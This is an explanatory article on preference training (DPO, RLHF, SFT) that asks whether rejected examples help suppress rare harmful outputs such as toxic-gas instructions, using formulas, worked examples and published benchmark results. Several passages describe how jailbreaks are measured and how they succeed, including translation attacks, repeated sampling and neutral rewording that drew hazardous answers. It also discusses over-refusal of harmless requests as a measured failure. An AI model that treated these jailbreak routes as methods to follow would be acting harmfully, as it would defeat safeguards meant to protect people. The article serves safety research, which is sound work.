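# Do rejected examples matter for suppressing specific dangerous behaviors?

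## Preference pairs and what it means to suppress a behavior

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust it to work as an assistant. Preference training makes this adjustment using examples that each contain a prompt and two answers, one of them labeled as better. Training makes the better answer, called the *chosen response*, more likely relative to the worse one, called the *rejected response*.

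Developers use such pairs both to improve answers in general and to stop a model from producing particular kinds of harmful output. Research on general improvement suggests that the rejected response contributes little. This may not hold for stopping particular harmful outputs, and whether it does affects what kind of safety data is worth collecting.

### One request, four responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for step-by-step instructions for producing a toxic gas at home. Four kinds of response are worth telling apart:

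- A refusal. The model declines, perhaps with a reason and an offer of other help.
- A safe partial answer. The model explains that some household chemicals are dangerous in combination, describes the symptoms of exposure and says when to call for help, but gives nothing that would serve as a recipe.
- A vague but harmful answer. The model goes along with the request and writes something shaped like instructions, without the substances, quantities or conditions that would make them usable.
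- A fully harmful answer. The model gives working instructions.

Safe partial answers are now a deliberate training target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between answering directly, giving high-level guidance within safety limits, and declining and suggesting alternatives. The training reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a fully harmful answer received zero reward however useful the user might find it. Whether a partial answer to the toxic-gas request should rank above a refusal depends on the developer's policy.

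Any two of the four responses can form a pair, which makes six combinations:

| Chosen | Rejected | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fully harmful | Nearly everything, from the opening words on |
| Safe partial | Fully harmful | Usable detail, on a shared topic |
| Refusal | Vague but harmful | Willingness to go along; neither has usable detail |
| Safe partial | Vague but harmful | Purpose and framing; both stay general |
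| Safe partial | Refusal (or the reverse) | Helpfulness; neither is harmful |
| Vague but harmful | Fully harmful | Degree of harm; the chosen response is itself bad |

A developer who uses a refusal as the chosen response still has to decide which response to use as the rejected one. In practice, the same good answer is often paired with several rejected ones. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which 95.8% of prompts have exactly one accepted response, while the average prompt has 2.32 rejected ones.

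Other developers use scores to choose the pairs. For the LLM-jp-4 models, a judge model rated the safety of several sampled answers from 1 to 5, and the developers took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They kept a prompt if its best answer scored above 3 and the gap between the two was at least 1 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). A pair with scores of 5 and 4 passes that filter, so the rejected response in a "safety" pair need not be harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also draws candidates from the model's own samples but discards any prompt for which no sample is safe, which rules out the last row of the table.

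### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no rejected responses. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and train the model to imitate the answers, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. SFT on the refusal makes the refusal more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, at least one other answer must become less likely, but the loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of harmful answers.

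Reward-based training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), brings in comparisons. Developers use preference pairs to fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

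The KL term measures how far the two models' distributions over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The scored answers are *on-policy*, meaning that the model in training wrote them, so a harmful answer gets its low score only when the model produces it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method on the observation that a language model's own probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, can play the part of the reward. Let $d(y)$ be an answer's *log-ratio*, the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio is zero when nothing has changed, positive when the answer has become more likely and negative when it has become less likely. The loss is

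$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,d(y_w) - \beta\,d(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's probability of ranking the pair correctly.

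$\beta$ sets how far the model has to move from the reference model before a pair counts as learned. With the refusal as the chosen response and the fully harmful answer as the rejected one, the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops to 0.22, and little pressure for further change remains. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.63, and training continues to widen the gap. A small $\beta$ therefore permits much more drift. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the common range at 0.03 to 0.1.

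The loss depends only on the gap. It would be the same if the refusal had kept its probability and the harmful answer had fallen to a quarter, or if the refusal had fallen by half and the harmful answer to an eighth. One of the main criticisms of DPO for safety in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is that a wider gap between safe and harmful answers does not ensure that the model reliably refuses.

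### Four outcomes

*Targeted suppression* means making a model less likely to produce one defined class of harmful output, such as working instructions for making toxic gas. It differs from raising the average quality of answers, and it can mean several things, because a model can do well on one safety test and badly on another.

Most work on preference data measures average answer quality. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the tested model's win rate, corrected for length so that long-winded answers gain no advantage. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses this kind of test to check whether a defense has damaged a model's answers to normal queries. A better score on such a test is very little evidence of how the model will respond to the toxic-gas request.

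The *refusal rate* is the share of undisguised harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *DOG-DPO* (2026) does this with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, counting a partial refusal as half. Developers also report the two separately. When Anthropic described its Opus 5 model in July 2026, it gave one rate for harmless responses to harmful requests and another for over-refusal. Counting refusals is awkward when a model gives a safe partial answer, which is safe without being a refusal. OpenAI now reports a "safe completion rate", which is based only on whether the response breaks the safety policy.

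Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to pin down. A *jailbreak* is a change to a harmful request, or to the settings under which the model runs, meant to obtain an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i),$$

where $q_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ the model's response to the attack, and $J$ a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, and the choice can swamp everything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. Attacks that relied on translation into less common languages had an ASR of 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence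 of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a language model that graded the content. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English.

Better judges treat vague but harmful answers as a separate case. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so many apparent successes contain little of use to an attacker. Their scoring method gives a refusal zero and grades any other response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is. These grades are then rescaled, so a response with 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets 0.125, and one with 5 for both gets 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the strongest judges break the decision into parts in this way.

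Even with a good judge, two ASRs may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, for a comparison to hold, both figures must estimate the same underlying quantity and the judge must validly measure it. For example, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. Counting any success in 90 tries will therefore make the same model look far more vulnerable than allowing only one try.

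*Residual hazardous capability* is the dangerous knowledge or skill that a model keeps after it has learned to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures the knowledge part with 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for the truly dangerous material. The subsets in current use total 3,668 questions (*ICCU*, 2026). Guessing yields 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Researchers usually also run a general knowledge test such as MMLU to see whether the model has lost harmless knowledge too.

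### Why a gain on one outcome need not carry over

Refusal can depend heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. It declined a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the wording sounded malicious, but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information. The model would have passed a test that used only the malicious wording.

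Refusal also hides what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge on which the model scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal and safe completion as correct raises the score to 90.00%. This is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but the raw score doesn't show whether it knew the answers to the 16 questions that make up the difference. In cybersecurity, refusal and capability rose together. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

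A model's average quality depends on its typical outputs, while suppressing a behavior usually concerns rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. They find that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and that much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

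Suppose one response in 1,000 to requests like the toxic-gas one contains working instructions. A test with 100 such requests, one response each, has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but 10,000 requests would produce about ten harmful answers on average. If training cut the rate to one in 100,000, the chance of any harmful answer in those 10,000 requests would fall to about 10%. Comparing typical answers would not show this very large gain in safety. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern without any jailbreak. Llama 2, an older open model, gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests when asked each one once. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the stricter judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

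This gives some reason to suspect that the rejected response matters more for suppression than for general quality. The chosen response shows the model what it should usually say. If that response is safe, only the rejected one can contain an example of the rare output that training is supposed to remove. But the suspicion is correct only if lowering the probability of one example also lowers the probability of the many other ways to say the same thing.

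### Three claims to test

The strongest claim is that the rejected response hardly matters. Pan and colleagues defend a version of this for DPO in general, because they found that the quality of the chosen response accounts for most of the gains. Their benchmarks cover conversation, general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics, but not refusals or jailbreaks. If the claim extends to suppression, keeping the same refusals as chosen responses and replacing fully harmful rejected responses with mediocre ones should produce about the same refusal rate, attack success rate (ASR) and hazardous-knowledge score.

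A rival claim is that the rejected response matters specifically for safety. If so, the same swap would leave AlpacaEval scores roughly unchanged but worsen at least one safety measure. It need not worsen all of them, because harmful rejected responses might, for example, lower ASR without removing the underlying knowledge.

The rejected response may also matter only if it is *hard*, meaning easy to confuse with the right answer. This idea comes from contrastive learning, where models learn by telling similar items apart. "Hard" can mean close in meaning to the chosen response, close to it in reward score, or likely under the model. In the toxic-gas example, a response can be hard in one of these senses but not another. The vague but harmful answer may get nearly the same safety score as the refusal, even though the two read nothing alike. Detailed instructions from an outside source cover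 the same subject as the safe partial answer, but an already cautious model would almost never write them.

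## What the mathematics of preference training says about the rejected response

Pan and colleagues argue from both theory and experiments that the rejected response hardly matters. Their theorems cover which answers a DPO update moves, where training ends if it runs to completion, and what happens when the rejected responses come from the model itself. The theorems support their claim for typical outputs, but for rare harmful outputs the same formulas often suggest that the rejected response does matter.

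### What one pair does to the model

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is the negative of the gradient, which for DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,d(y).$$

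Here $d(y)$ is again the answer's log-ratio to the reference model. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $w$ is the model's probability of ranking the pair incorrectly. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the pair separates, so pairs with an easily learned refusal may stop contributing much to training early on. If the refusal has doubled in probability and the harmful answer has halved, $w$ is 0.20 with $\beta = 1$ but still 0.47 with $\beta = 0.1$.

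The same weight multiplies both halves of the pair, so nothing in a single update favors the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rejected response dominates. It points out that DPO can reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. It also shows that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows as one over that probability. This second point is weaker than it looks, because a model adjusts probabilities only through scores. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and that conversion cancels the one-over-probability factor.

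### Answers that appear in no pair

Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues concerns answers missing from the data. If a high-quality answer $y_h$ never appears in a pair for prompt $x$, a training step leaves its probability unchanged:

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h\mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h\mid x).$$

They conclude that developers should make sure good answers are in the data. But the proof doesn't depend on $y_h$ being good, so it also shows that DPO has no direct way to suppress a harmful answer that no pair contains. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the result for any response.

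If an answer does appear in the comparisons, its probability rises when it wins more often than the current model predicts and falls when it wins less often (Proposition 4.2). Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of a harmful answer that always loses.

Read literally, "unchanged" is too strong. The proof treats each answer's log-ratio to the reference model as free to vary independently, but probabilities must add up to one, so, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes, changing one output necessarily affects the others. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to the toxic-gas request: a refusal R at 60%, and two different sets of working instructions, A at 30% and B at 10%. Train it on the single pair "R over A" until R's weight (before rescaling to a total of one) has doubled and A's has halved. The probabilities become 83% for R, 10% for A and 7% for B. B falls by almost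 a third without appearing in any pair, only because R now takes a larger share of the total. B still falls much less than A, and goes from a third as likely as A to two-thirds as likely.

DPO can also make responses outside the preference data more likely. It sometimes lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one (likelihood displacement), and the lost probability must go to other responses. Cho and colleagues observed it moving to responses outside the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a third response that had been likely before DPO and found that its probability rose during training, although it was not a preferred response.

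### Where training ends

Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the same for rejected responses. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the data then contain "$a$ over $b$" with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and "$b$ over $a$" with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO is a form of logistic regression, so at the optimum the model's odds match the odds in the data:

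$$\exp\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,/\,\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)\,/\,\pi_l(b)}.$$

Substituting the definition of $\hat r$ and solving for the model gives Theorem 4.3:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Training takes the ratio of how often each answer appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected, and raises that ratio to the power $1/\beta$. It then multiplies the answer's original probability by the result and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

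Both assumptions behind this formula are doubtful in practice. The two answers are not drawn independently when a developer takes the best and worst of the same batch of samples, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for each pair of answers that doesn't need independence but does need the comparisons to be consistent with a single underlying score. The formula also describes the exact minimum of the loss, and Kim and colleagues say that training often misses this minimum because of limited model capacity and imperfect optimization.

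Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can be. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the trained model is $\pi_w$, so it copies the chosen responses, including their mistakes.

But the formula contains only the ratio of chosen to rejected, so one can just as well hold the chosen responses fixed and let the rejected ones do the teaching. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, do this. They take chosen responses from the reference model itself and ask which rejected distribution would lead DPO to a given target model $\pi^*$. The answer is

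$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the target for the three-answer model is 99.8% refusals and 0.1% each for A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the rejected responses should be about 90% A, 10% B and almost no refusals. Training reaches the target even though 40% of the *chosen* responses are harmful, because the rejected responses contain all the information about what to avoid. Nobody would build a safety dataset this way, but the example shows that the mathematics alone doesn't make the chosen response more important than the rejected one.

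### Two rejected distributions, one rare answer

Pan and colleagues argue that rejected responses often matter little. They consider two rejected distributions that differ a lot, but only on answers for which $\pi_w$ is small. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then likely to be small for those answers under either distribution, so the two trained models may perform similarly.

This is reasonable for average quality, but harmful answers rarely appear as chosen responses in a safety dataset, so the argument excludes the answers that matter for suppression.

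The size of the effect shows up in a made-up example, which does not come from Pan and colleagues. Keep the same three answers and the same starting model, with 60% for R, 30% for A and 10% for B. Let the chosen responses be 98% R, 1% A and 1% B, the harmful ones being labeling errors. Set $\beta = 1$ and compare a rejected set made up mostly of A with one made up mostly of B:

| Rejected responses (R, A, B) | Final R | Final A | Final B |
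|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 99.77% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 99.47% | 0.51% | 0.02% |

For A, the calculation in the first row is $0.3 \times 0.01/0.8 = 0.00375$, divided by the total for all three answers, 5.894. In the second row it is $0.3 \times 0.01/0.1 = 0.03$, divided by 5.911.

Both models refuse more than 99% of the time, and their refusal rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so an ordinary comparison of typical answers would not distinguish them. But one gives answer A about 51 times in 10,000 requests, eight times as often as the other, which gives it about 6 times. The total rate of harmful answers differs less, by a factor of 2.3, because each dataset is best at suppressing the answer it contains most often. The choice of rejected responses therefore matters moderately if A and B are equally dangerous, and a lot if A is a working recipe and B is a vague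 one.

The disagreement is about what "similar" means. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for A is 0.0125 in one case and 0.1 in the other, compared with 9.8 for the refusal. Both ratios for A are close to zero in absolute terms, which is what matters for average quality, but they differ by a factor of eight, and this relative difference is what matters for rare outputs.

A smaller $\beta$ widens the gap, because the ratio is raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, A's final probability is about one in 1.2 million under the A-heavy dataset and one in 19,000 under the B-heavy one, a 64-fold difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top of the range that Pan and colleagues call common, the difference is about a billionfold.

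This billionfold gap is not evidence that rejected responses matter enormously, because the two probabilities are roughly $6 \times 10^{-30}$ and $6 \times 10^{-21}$, and neither model would ever give answer A. Real training would also not come close to these values. Even in the less extreme case, the log-odds of R over A would have to rise by 46, and Pan and colleagues' runs make only two passes over the data.

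A small $\beta$ is more worrying when a type of response is nearly missing from the rejected set. If the chosen responses stay the same but the rejected ones are 10% R, 89.95% A and 0.05% B, then B is chosen over a refusal about twice as often as a refusal is chosen over B, because B is so rare among the rejected responses. With $\beta = 1$, B ends at 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it ends at 99.5%, and the model almost always answers with harmful instructions. This rejected set differs from those in the table only where $\pi_w$ is small, so Pan and colleagues' argument also requires that the rejected distribution not be tiny there. A developer could violate this condition without any labeling errors, by including pairs in which a vague but harmful answer is chosen over a fully harmful one.

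Suppose instead that the data are clean and every chosen response is a refusal. Then $\pi_w$ is zero for A and B. At the optimum, the probability of any harmful answer that appears among the rejected responses goes to zero, however often it appears. For a harmful answer in neither set, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the formula gives no prediction. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, a model minimizes the DPO loss if it gives no probability to any listed rejected response and some probability to every chosen one. If the only pair is "R over A", a model that answers with B 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time has as low a loss as one that always refuses. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, since B became less likely in the earlier calculation, but the loss does not rule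 it out. With clean data, then, which harmful answers appear among the rejected responses matters much more than how often each one appears.

### Rejecting the model's own answers

Theorem 4.5 covers a setup in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. For small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\Big),$$

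which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Pan and colleagues found nearly identical results for the two methods on general benchmarks.

The proof has two main steps. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $w$ stays close to one-half for every pair. With equal weights, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel out. The model pushes down each answer in proportion to how often it gives that answer, and since the probabilities must still add up to one, the average effect is zero:

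$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0.$$

The small variations in $w$ that remain produce the drift penalty.

The cancellation depends on using *all* of the model's samples as rejected responses, good and bad alike. For a model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000, that means 999 of every 1,000 rejected responses are harmless, and most may themselves be refusals. Safety developers usually don't work this way. If they keep a sample as a rejected response only when a judge finds it harmful, the sum runs over the set $H$ of harmful answers instead of over everything, and the same algebra gives

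$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\in H}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(H\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(H\mid x)$ is the total probability of a harmful answer. This is not zero. Training now directly lowers the probability of the whole harmful class, which is what targeted suppression asks for and what supervised fine-tuning lacks. So Theorem 4.5 is a good reason to expect little from unfiltered rejected responses, and says little about filtered ones. Filtering is expensive, however. At one harmful answer in 1,000, a developer needs about 1,000 samples for each rejected response, and the method can only find harmful answers that the model still gives often enough to sample.

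### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat a model as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every prompt and answer. If that were accurate, suppressing harmful outputs through rejected examples would be hopeless, because there are far too many ways to write a recipe for anyone to list them. Real models use the same parameters for all their answers, so training on one harmful answer changes the others too. To a first approximation, one step of size $\eta$ on the pair "R over A" changes another answer B by

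$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(B) \;\approx\; \eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(R) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A)\big).$$

The probability of B falls if it depends on the parameters in much the same way as the probability of A does, and rises if its dependence is more like R's. The same expression holds when B answers a different prompt. Two plainly written recipes for the same gas probably depend on the parameters in similar ways. A recipe hidden in a story or written in another language may have less in common with a plainly written one.

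Sharing parameters between answers can also do harm. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a model with three answers (best, middling and worst) and a single parameter. The model can make the middling answer more likely only by making the best one less likely. If most of the training pairs compare the middling answer with the worst, DPO makes the middling answer more likely, and the best ends up less likely than it was before training. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. Large models are far less constrained, but the example shows that when answers share parameters, the mix of comparisons can determine which answers become more likely.

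There is some evidence that a rejected response affects how a model answers other prompts. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyze DPO with a simplified model of shared features, in which a rejected response helps if it moves those features in a direction that improves performance. To test this, they trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using incorrect programs as rejected responses, and then paired those programs with the wrong prompts. The mismatched programs still gave better results than gibberish of the same length at every model size, by up to 1.28 percentage points. Programs with their words shuffled also did better than gibberish. By analogy, rejecting a harmful answer to one request may help suppress harmful answers to others. But the gains are small, and the test measured correct code, not refusals.

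The chosen and rejected responses may also teach different things. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the DPO gradient into a chosen half and a rejected half, and measured throughout training which half was moving the model toward the answers it would eventually give. The chosen half contributed most on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half contributed more early in training and the rejected half contributed more later. Jailbreaks are also unlike the training prompts, so rejected responses might matter more for resisting jailbreaks than for refusing plain harmful requests. However, the unfamiliar prompts in this experiment were ordinary requests for help, not attempts to trick the model.

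## Experiments on general helpfulness

Pan and colleagues tested their theorems on general-purpose benchmarks. Improving the chosen responses helped the model a lot, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues had already argued in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that a bad chosen response does more damage than a good rejected one. A model has many good ways to answer a prompt, so making a few of them less likely does little harm, whereas making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from the good ones. But other groups have found that the rejected response can matter a great deal, even for general quality.

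### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues started from Tulu-3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts after filtering) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603), and gave each prompt five responses from various sources. A reward model scored the responses, which were then ranked as best, high, medium, low or worst. They trained two series of models with DPO, one that always used the best response as the chosen example and varied the rank of the rejected one, and another that always used the worst response as the rejected example and varied the rank of the chosen one. They set $\beta = 0.1$ and averaged each model's benchmark results over three runs.

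These are the UltraFeedback results, in percent. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. MMLU tests general knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training data (chosen over rejected) | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
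| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Best, with no rejected response (SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
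| Best over the model's own fresh samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

When the best response was always chosen, the AlpacaEval score fell only from 36.5% to 33.6% as the rejected response went from the worst tier to the high tier. When the worst response was always rejected, the score rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. Uneven spacing between the tiers doesn't explain the difference, because the rejected responses covered a wider range of average reward scores (5.3 points) than the chosen ones (4.0 points). Per point of reward, improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score by about 2.7 percentage points, while worsening the rejected one raised it by about 0.5.

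The asymmetry is much weaker on the other four benchmarks. Changing the rejected tier moves MMLU by 2.3 points, and changing the chosen tier moves it by 3.4. For IFEval the figures are 1.4 and 1.6, and for GSM8K they are both 1.8. The high-over-worst model also beats the best-over-high model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. The UltraFeedback evidence that chosen responses dominate therefore comes mostly from AlpacaEval, and to a lesser extent from TruthfulQA.

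Pan and colleagues also report no steady trend as the rejected response gets better or worse. Their Open Assistant 2 results support this, but on UltraFeedback, scores on three benchmarks (AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval) rise at every step as the rejected response gets worse. Some of these steps are too small to mean much. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 35% has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points, and its scores for the low, medium and high tiers are practically indistinguishable.

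### The same chosen responses with a different gap

Making the rejected response worse also widens the quality gap between it and the chosen response. To isolate the effect of this gap, Pan and colleagues built pairs of datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a second comparison, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by only 0.8 points.

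They also improved both the chosen and rejected responses while keeping the gap between them roughly constant. This raised AlpacaEval scores by 7.1 points where the gap was small and 8.7 where it was large. Making the rejected responses two to three reward points better did no visible harm.

The last two rows of the table test the prediction that rejecting the model's own fresh samples amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. Online DPO and continued SFT score within a point of each other on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, where online DPO scores 37.6% and continued SFT 35.8%. SFT alone scores higher on AlpacaEval than training on three of the four datasets that pair the best response with a fixed rejected one.

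But the same rows suggest that rejected responses help on MMLU and IFEval. SFT on the best responses left both scores slightly below the starting model's, while DPO on best-over-worst pairs raised them by 2.7 and 3.1 points. Some of this gap may be due to other differences between the methods, since DPO compares the model with a reference model and the SFT runs used a higher learning rate.

Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% of the best-over-low pairs with pairs that included one of the starting model's own responses. This raised AlpacaEval from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger effect than any change of rejected tier. For each of these prompts, they sampled eight responses from the model and kept the highest-scoring one. If it outscored the existing chosen response, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, it became the rejected one. The gain could therefore have come from the new chosen responses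 or the new rejected ones.

### Rejected responses that are too good or too bad

Pan and colleagues cite *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) as earlier support. Khaki, Li and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, and the rejected response was either the lowest-scoring one or a random pick from the rest. On an older version of AlpacaEval, the win rate was 72.5% with the lowest-scoring rejected responses and 70.0% with the random ones. With a second set of prompts, the rates were 69.2% and 69.9%. The standard errors were about 2.6 points, so both comparisons are effectively ties.

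The same models differed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Models trained with the lowest-scoring responses as the rejected examples scored 5.34 and 5.24. Those trained with random rejected responses scored 5.07 and 5.04, below the 5.12 the model scored before preference training. Khaki and colleagues suggest that random picks make training noisy because some of them are good responses. Pan and colleagues describe the two approaches as performing similarly, which fits only the AlpacaEval results. The experiment is too small to settle much, because it used 300 AlpacaEval questions and MT-Bench has only 80.

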